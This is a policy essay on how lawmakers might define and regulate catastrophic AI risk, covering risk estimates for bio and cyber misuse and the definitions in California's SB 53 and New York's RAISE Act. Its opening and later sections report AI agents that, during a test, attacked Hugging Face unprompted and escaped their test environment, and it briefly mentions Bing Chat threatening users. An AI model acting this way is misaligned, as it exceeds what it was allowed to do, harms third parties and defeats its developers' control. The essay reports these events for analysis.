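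The intrusion is evidence about loss of control rather than misuse, because nobody involved meant to do harm. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The intrusion is still indirect evidence about misuse, because someone with a similar model and no safeguards could deliberately use the same skills against a target. OpenAI also warns that attackers may start to use groups of autonomous agents.

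OpenAI also says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity. If so, the danger came from an unguarded model inside the company, and a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it. There had been warning signs in May, when agents used an internal software tool to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI did not expect, and in early July, when they compromised the same tool and caused an outage.

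### From test results to expected harm

None of these results tells a legislator how much harm to expect. Risk modellers try to work that out by splitting an attack into parts and putting a number on each. Their basic formula is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A model adds to the risk if it raises any of the three. If an attack has several necessary steps, its chance of success is the chance that the first step succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on.

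In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applies this method to a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He compares a baseline with a hypothetical future in which models enable an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and help plan the attack.

| | Baseline | With the hypothetical models |
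|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that any of them tries in a given year | 0.75% | 5.25% |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if an epidemic starts | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The second row follows from the third and fourth. Righetti sets the rate of attempts separately for each level of training, at between 1 and 30 people per 100 million each year. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable have less training and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. The last row is not the exact product of the two above it (0.15 per cent of 2.5 million is 3,750), which is normal when a modeller simulates wide ranges instead of multiplying single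 values.

The expected 14,000 deaths a year is a long-run average. In roughly 99 years out of 100, this kind of attack would cause no epidemic deaths, but in the remaining year it could kill millions. Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers, which gave a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a separate survey, asked 46 experts about any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

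All of these increases are conditional, and no laboratory trial has yet shown that the main condition in Righetti's scenario holds. In the Active Site trial, a ten-point rise over the group without models would have meant about 17 per cent of the people with models finishing, but 5 per cent did. A rise that large is at the very edge of the trial's margin of error, and the trial's tasks did not make up a complete virus-building project.

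### Where the estimates are weakest

The most uncertain number in the biological estimate is how many people would attempt an attack. No dataset can supply a rate as low as a few people per hundred million, and the result scales with that rate. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly risk with the hypothetical models runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and its low end equals the central estimate without them. The range for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Anterola and colleagues argue that in biology nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm, so attack data could correct a bad estimate only if attacks happened. Estimates therefore depend on expert judgement, and the experts in the Active Site survey were wrong by a factor of five on a question whose answer could be checked.

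Modelling an attack as a chain of steps can lead to overestimates or underestimates of the risk. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting through the laboratory work, a model that doubles the quality of the planning cannot raise the overall chance above 1 per cent. Large gains on question sets may therefore add little danger. But an attacker may have more than one way to complete a step. Two independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give almost 2 per cent together, so counting only one understates the risk. Laboratory robots and better design software could also weaken the physical barriers that now keep the overall chance low.

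Models of cyber risk can draw on real incidents, but their estimates are hardly more reliable. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine. For the rest, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one real expert checked its answers for implausible values. For the one attack with both kinds of estimate, the humans estimated a larger increase in risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

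Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses, which they put very roughly at $500 billion. Almost three-quarters of the increase comes from phishing and other routine crime. The estimate therefore describes a very large number of small losses, while California's $1 billion threshold concerns a single incident. It also leaves out what defenders would gain from the same model. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added routine crime, the estimated increase would fall to about $31 billion.

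Regulators don't yet have an accepted method for modeling AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement on what counts as the state of the art, though European guidance already tells developers to use it. The methods used in nuclear and aerospace engineering assume that someone can list the ways a system might fail, which is hard for a model that people use for almost anything.

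Even a reliable risk estimate would need to be compared with a limit on acceptable risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers on how clearly they define the risk they are willing to accept, and none reached 25 per cent. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Under most of these frameworks, a developer that accepted Righetti's estimate of a 1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic could still argue that it had kept its promises.

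## Is it too early to regulate for catastrophe?

Given estimates this uncertain, sceptics say that legislatures should wait until someone has shown the danger to be real, while advocates say that by then it may be too late to prevent it. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern generative AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The dilemma is that safeguards adopted on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but a government that waits for better evidence may have no time left to prepare.

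### Two ways to be wrong

| Mistake | What happens | Who pays | Can anyone correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting too early | Rules aim at the wrong danger or demand useless safeguards | Developers, their customers and people who needed the delayed products | Usually, by repeal, but the lost time is gone |
| Acting too late | An attack succeeds that a safeguard would have stopped | Mostly people who had no part in building or using the model | Only for the next attack |

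The second mistake looks worse, but its probability and the cost of the rule also matter. A rule that costs C a year and prevents a share r of a loss L is worth having if the yearly chance of the loss is above C ÷ (r × L). Take the $500 billion loss from the earlier example and a rule that prevents half of it on average. If the rule costs $100 million a year, it is worth having when the yearly chance is above 1 in 2,500. If it slows the whole field and costs $50 billion a year, the chance has to be above 1 in 5. Evidence too weak to justify a slowdown may therefore still justify a filter. Some people would accept the cost of a slowdown. A column in The Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), acknowledges that slowing innovation will be hard but calls it the right decision.

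The formula leaves out one advantage of waiting, which is that legislators may learn the actual chance of catastrophe. This helps only if waiting produces evidence and the delayed rule will still work.

### Is the danger only speculation?

Sceptics point to the absence of victims. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, and Newsom asked in his veto message for an approach based on empirical evidence. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check a forecast against. In the subtitle of a 2024 essay, they call such numbers speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), an op-ed from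 the R Street Institute, compares AI fears to failed prophecies such as the one tied to the Mayan calendar.

These criticisms weaken predictions of extinction the most. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* dismisses extinction and suspects AI companies of hyping their products, yet still favors regulation. It cites Anthropic's disclosures that Iran had used its AI to attack American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to make biological weapons. The attempt to make weapons does not show that anyone could succeed, but it does show that the kind of attacker assumed in risk models exists.

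*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenges the idea that evidence will emerge if everyone waits. Companies choose what to reveal, and Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later find what they wrote. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded.

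Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, such as releasing it. Process rules govern how a developer works, for example by requiring it to register a model or report an incident. They accept that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, records of computing power and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted 14, while the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

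Developers may object that paperwork is a burden and leads to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this paperwork, and that heavier rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers. The first reply is weaker for a company that has made no such promises. The second depends on lawmakers reading ambiguous test results carefully, an optimistic assumption given how often people quote the companies' precautions as proof of danger.

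*Pitfalls* also compares calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation for decades. It notes that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article asking for a high standard of evidence had business ties that the article did not list. The comparison is a reason to be wary of the sceptics' motives, but it can't show that they are wrong about AI. And one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the California Report, which favours requiring developers to publish information about their systems.

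The California Report argues that there can be evidence of a danger before anyone has died from it. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Physicists can make that prediction because they have a reliable theory of nuclear explosions, but there is no comparable theory of what a novice with a chatbot will manage in a laboratory. The report's other methods, such as simulations, adversarial testing and comparison with past cases, suit AI better.

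### Does a model add much to existing tools?

A model can be dangerous without being much more dangerous than a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around this point. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what older technology already allows or, for a model with published weights, beyond what closed models allow too. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their analysis:

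1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences already in place.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the open model adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk of most of them. They concluded that the research was insufficient. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and argued against any new kind of regulation until we understand the marginal risk. Under Casado's test, a lack of measurements favours the developer. The measurements are still missing. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with the existing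 alternatives.

Some of the early reassurances are also out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited automated searches for software flaws as a case where the marginal risk was low. Two years later, models were completing simulated attacks on whole company networks.

The California Report also tells policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, so the idea doesn't belong to one side. The difficulty is choosing a baseline, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether it should include the AI systems already on the market. If it does, each company can excuse a dangerous release by pointing to its rivals. If every new model adds 10 per cent to the risk left by the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk is 2.6 times what it was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and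 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of the same effect. The concern is practical, since Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors, as Stelling and colleagues found.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of an attack without any language model, using historical rates and incident reports, and then adds the models' effect. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the danger doesn't exist without AI. The baseline's size also matters. *Risk thresholds* points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks, so regulators should count the added deaths, not the percentage.

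### Would other defences work better?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI, but they would put most of the effort somewhere other than the model. Their 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. By resilience they mean society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They develop the argument in a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

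Nuclear controls are partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The techniques are well known, and models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would have to license releases, restrict open weights and police access to commercial models. It would also have to tighten these controls as the technology advanced.

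Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop the attack at a later step. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials and pay experts to look for gaps. These measures work even against attackers who don't use AI. Tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have used them more effectively than attackers because they have fuller access to their own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the United States already has a national policy for screening nucleic acids, the material of genes.

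Defenders need time, however, and a limit on release can give them some. In October 2026 a leak led to the announcement of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, one day before the fix was ready. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191* describes most of the internet scrambling to respond. A few months' head start would greatly help a hospital with one overworked technician. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and think that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. They also admit that the American government has been poor at the patient coordination that resilience requires.

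Proponents of resilience count it as an advantage that their approach imposes no costs on AI companies. But hospitals and taxpayers then pay to defend against a danger that developers helped to create, which is the externality that advocates of mandatory safeguards complain about. Governments can require safeguards in models while also strengthening defences elsewhere, just as cities have both building codes and fire brigades.

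### Open models and small companies

Rules written for large companies with closed models may not suit other developers. Kapoor and colleagues write that publishing a model's weights lets hospitals run it without sending patient data to its developer, lets scientists examine and reproduce results, and leaves fewer industries dependent on a handful of suppliers. But a law that required developers to monitor or recall their models would in practice ban open release, because developers can do neither once the weights are public.

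Released weights cannot be recalled, which is also a reason to check a model before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses the open model DeepSeek-R1 as its example. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around the model's refusals, and further training can weaken its protections. The framework would reserve the most scrutiny for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and apply less to models that only match what is already cheap and widely available.

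For now, compute thresholds exempt nearly all small companies, since few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. That protection may not last, because if legislators lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, the rules will cover smaller companies. Those companies could manage to publish a safety plan, but having to win approval before release would be much harder on them, so the objection that regulation burdens small companies is a serious one against requiring approval.

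### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought an industry's regulation is usually "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than their regulators. Even without bribery, a regulator that depends on the industry for expertise can gradually adopt the industry's view. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and universities, could use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition.

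Leading companies may want expensive rules that keep rivals out or weak rules that head off strong ones, and these two forms of capture call for different remedies. The clearest recent evidence fits the second form. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Mowshowitz describes as similar to a pending proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A legislature worried about weak rules should have independent experts draft stronger ones. Waiting would not help, because an industry that can shape a law can also benefit when there is no law.

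### Harms that are already happening

Other critics object more to the attention the rules consume than to the rules themselves. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" the policy debate that September, after the Hugging Face intrusion and the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of debate, so that journalists defer to insiders and treat everyone else as sceptics.

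*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) offers a more careful version, the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which holds that people notice vivid catastrophes and overlook damage that builds up through daily use, such as flattery that distorts judgement, manipulation and the slow loss of privacy. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar case about addiction and the loss of skills, and raises the concern that corporate research determines which risks count as important. These arguments raise the question of whether attention to catastrophic risks leaves less for everything else, but they don't imply that catastrophic risks are small.

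Warnings about catastrophe don't seem to distract individuals from AI's current harms. In a study by Hoes and Gilardi, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people exposed to warnings about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether such warnings drive the hype around AI, since ChatGPT probably increased both investment and fear.

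Governments have limited staff and time, so a focus on catastrophe can draw attention away from other harms. The California Report interprets Newsom's request as being about frontier models, so it leaves out jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. This is a small example of the narrowing that critics describe. But California has also passed a law on watermarking AI-generated content, and the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October complained about both harm to users and self-improving models in the same lawsuits. The critics' objection is a good reason to legislate on other dangers as well as the largest one.

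### Where the sides really disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when people discuss specific rules. In a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with three of the field's most alarmed forecasters that the law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures. They all wanted regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to control releases or slow development, and it depends on four questions.

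One unresolved question is how much AI models help someone carry out a biological attack. If laboratory skill and materials remain the main obstacles, screening DNA orders will do more good than restricting a chatbot. Restricting the model becomes the better option if models can teach the skill or robots can replace it. The trials so far are too small and too old to settle this for today's models.

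The speed of AI progress matters because legislation is slow. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can wait before acting on a danger that grows over twenty years, but not on one that grows over a single year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as businesses adapt to it. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the boldest forecasts of capability came true but asks where the growth and job losses are. This is a good argument about employment, but it doesn't carry over to misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, an attacker does not have to wait for a company to reorganise its departments.

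The case for waiting depends partly on whether small harms come before catastrophic ones. Sceptics are thinking of computer worms, which caused harm early and often, and defenders learned from each attack. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that pattern, since it alarmed people without doing much damage. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reports hearing a leader at one AI laboratory say that the intrusion had substantially increased his fear of losing control. Another insider compared the moment to December 2019, just before the Covid pandemic, when there was a warning but few people acted on it. In biology, there may be no small attacks to learn from. Waiting for evidence is therefore easier to defend in cybersecurity than in biology, even though the evidence of danger is already strong in cybersecurity and still weak in biology.

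It also matters whether governments can revise a rule that turns out to be wrong. The California Report recommends thresholds that officials can update or replace, but it also warns that early choices tend to persist. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that government powers will only grow, as when terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand surveillance by the FBI. They also describe how the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Reporting duties are easier to undo than a licensing agency, which is another reason to start with them.

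### Who has changed position

Newsom's position changed the most in practice. In June 2025, nine months after his veto, the Governor of California's office (2025) welcomed the California Report as a framework for guardrails, and three months later he signed SB 53. The new law was milder than the bill he had vetoed, so signing it was not a simple reversal, but the evidence had also changed. The California Report says that signs of weapons risk and loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft. In April 2025, OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks. These were the companies' own assessments, which is partly why the report recommends outside checks.

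Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* describes Ball as the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. Ball opposes almost all AI regulation, but in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* he makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, which he calls "not hypothetical" because models might already enable devastating cyberattacks on hospitals and banks. He also argues that officials will try to control these models once they grasp what the models can do, so people who distrust the state should help write narrow rules first. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the developers.

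Forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. When the alarmed forecasters in the Asterisk essay published their scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything a person can do were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they had pushed these to 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later their group, the AI Futures Project, shortened its forecasts again, as did the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Paul Christiano. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, traces much of this to METR's report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. He agrees with the direction but worries that some people are overreacting. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, says the underlying reason is that AI is now speeding up AI research.

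In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) says he once considered research on rogue AI a waste of talent, but changed his mind because the worried experts had predicted events better than the critics he trusted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supports him on capabilities. He checked 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except company leaders had underestimated progress. But forecasters who correctly predicted how fast models would improve could still be wrong about how much harm the models will do.

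Narayanan has changed his position less. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he maintained that AI remains a normal technology "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. The psychologist Steven Pinker still rejects the main argument for superintelligence because, he argues, intelligence is not a single quantity and no machine can know the world without observing it. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models has been more capable than the last, whatever one calls the quality that increased. Pinker's objection is about a machine that outthinks humanity, so it offers little reassurance about someone with a grudge who uses a model that already knows more virology than most virologists.

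## How does American law define catastrophic risk?

A legislature that acts before a catastrophe has happened has to define one in advance. California did so in SB 53, and New York has since copied the definition almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, to which a frontier developer would materially contribute through its development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

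- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both a qualifying harm and a qualifying cause, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them as alternatives. A nerve agent that could kill ten people does not qualify because the harm is too small, and neither does a $3 billion loss from a cause outside the statute's list.

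### The elements of the definition

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. The law sets a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its probability. Suppose a developer accepts that its model raises the annual probability of an engineered epidemic by one in a thousand. At Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the model adds 2,500 expected deaths a year, but the developer could still argue that the risk is too remote to be material.

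Because California's definition concerns risk, it can apply before anyone is hurt. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered and escaped their test environment. This conduct fits the causes listed in the definition. The damage was far below $1 billion, and the intrusion was not a catastrophe in California's sense, but it is evidence about whether a similar model could cause one.

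A developer can contribute materially to a harm without being its only cause, so the definition can still cover harm that results from an attacker's decision to misuse the model. The word "storage" extends the definition to a company whose poorly guarded weights are stolen, and "use" extends it to models that a company runs only internally.

The statute counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the total must exceed 50 people. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes software and data. The statute does not define "serious injury" or "single incident". An epidemic that starts with one release is presumably a single incident, however far it spreads, but it is less clear whether five poisonings in five towns, all planned with the same model, would count as one.

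*SB 53*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, justifies the listed causes by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. Each cause involves something that used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can pull that information together and guide the person through making one.

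The list has a large gap in its coverage of misuse. If a criminal gets a model to write malware and then runs the attack personally, the cyber clause does not cover the attack, even if it shuts hospitals across a state, because a human is supervising it. The clause probably does cover an attack by an agent that the criminal gives a target and then leaves unsupervised. A court would have to decide how much supervision counts as meaningful. Only the weapons clause plainly covers misuse that a person supervises throughout.

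SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as property damage. The most important exclusion for misuse covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model".

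Those last words settle part of the argument about baselines. A developer can defend its model by showing that textbooks or websites offer similar information, but not by showing that other models do, even if all of them do. The statute leaves open whether a model's answer counts as a public source once somebody posts it on a public website.

### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

The definition goes back to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. An early version used the term "hazardous capability". According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this meant that a model could enable mass casualties or $500 million in damage in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used "critical harm" instead and replaced that comparison with an exclusion for public information. It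 also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 53 dropped the catch-all and added a casualty figure, which changed as the bill moved through the Assembly. New York was working on its own bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Cyberattacks covered | Single incident only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
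| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Attacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives precise instructions for | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Attacks that the model conducts or assists | No, a scheme or course of conduct also counts |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Crimes that the model commits with no meaningful human intervention | No |
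| SB 53, final text, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Attacks with no meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| RAISE Act, 2026 version | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Attacks with no meaningful human oversight | Yes |

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's casualty threshold as more than 100 people, high enough to capture "only the most dire situations". By the committee's September analysis, the threshold had fallen to more than 50. That analysis lists the amendments that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but it omits this change, which widened the bill. The legislature's findings do not explain why it chose 50 people or $1 billion, so it is safest to treat both figures as political judgements about how much harm counts as catastrophic.

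The narrower definition probably matters more than the halved figure. Under the July draft, a model that merely assisted a human hacker could have met the definition, and so could a long campaign of linked attacks. The final text excludes most cases of both kinds.

### New York's version

Under New York's original bill, harm caused by a person's misuse of a model would have met the definition only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

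Legislators removed that rule when they rewrote the law in 2026. "Catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's harms, causes and exclusions, including the one for equity. The law still lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that the computing and revenue thresholds also match California's.

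The two laws differ in scope. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Four test cases

Suppose that a frontier model is involved in each of these cases.

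| Case | Enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed cause? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with releasing a pathogen that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| The same, but the model only repeats public information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outside, under the public-information exclusion |
| A chatbot is linked to 30 separate deaths | No | No | Probably not | Outside |
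| False news from a model wipes $2 billion off share prices | No, because equity does not count | Yes | Probably not | Outside |

Whether the pathogen case qualifies depends on how badly people are hurt. If 15 of the 60 had only a few days of fever, 45 serious injuries would remain, and the case would not meet the definition.

Whether the public-information exclusion applies depends on what "substantially similar form" means. The exclusion clearly covers a model that recites one published protocol. But if a model combines forty papers, corrects their mistakes and adapts the method to the user's equipment, the result has not been published anywhere, even if every fact in it is public. The better reading is that this help still counts toward catastrophic risk, because the Assembly committee cited a model's ability to combine information as a reason for listing weapons help.

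The chatbot case would be no different if 3,000 people had died in separate incidents. California addresses such harm in another law, SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) lists the law's main parts as disclosures, safety protocols and a right for individuals to sue.

The last case would probably fall outside the definition even without the equity exclusion, because spreading false news is not on the list of causes. The definition would cover an unsupervised agent that stole $2 billion from a bank, or one whose cyberattack destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment. But if the attack destroyed $400 million of equipment and the owner's shares then lost $20 billion in value, only the $400 million would count.

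### What the thresholds leave out

A numerical threshold gives developers and officials the same standard, and a high one limits the law to a few extreme dangers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 largely for this reason. But such a threshold can also exclude serious harm for reasons unrelated to how much people suffer.

Cumulative harm is the clearest example. Most of the added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated would not count, because it consists of many small losses. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" might have covered a large, organised fraud.

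SB 53's definition also leaves out disruption that causes little physical harm. If an unsupervised AI agent cut off a city's water for a week, but nobody was seriously hurt and little property was damaged, the incident would not qualify, though most residents would call it a catastrophe. SB 1047's catch-all provision might have covered it. The law firm Goodwin points out that SB 53 does not address more immediate risks either, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes if other laws cover those risks.

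SB 53 will also gradually cover smaller losses without being amended, because it does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures with inflation every year. At 3 per cent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Both laws also depend on how much computing power went into the model. If a model built with fewer than 10^26 operations helped someone kill 5,000 people, the danger would not be a catastrophic risk under the main definition. California's whistleblower rules are wider, because they apply the same test to any foundation model from a frontier developer. They can therefore protect an employee who reports a danger from a smaller model, even though the law's publication duties do not cover that model.

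The argument for a compute threshold is that it exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that even the few companies covered would bear a light burden, since they carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. The Institute for Law & AI's comment, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), also defends thresholds as a way to keep regulation narrow, but warns that numerical ones are especially likely to go out of date. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) anticipated that the law may also reach more developers as more models cross the threshold.

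The more serious problem is that the threshold excludes smaller models. In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that a law about large ones could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later has the same 10^26 threshold, so his objection applies to it too. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

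Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce made a related complaint about SB 53, which reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a smaller firm can build a powerful model. The groups had other reasons for wanting the bill changed, but the California Report had made the same criticism of thresholds based on company size.

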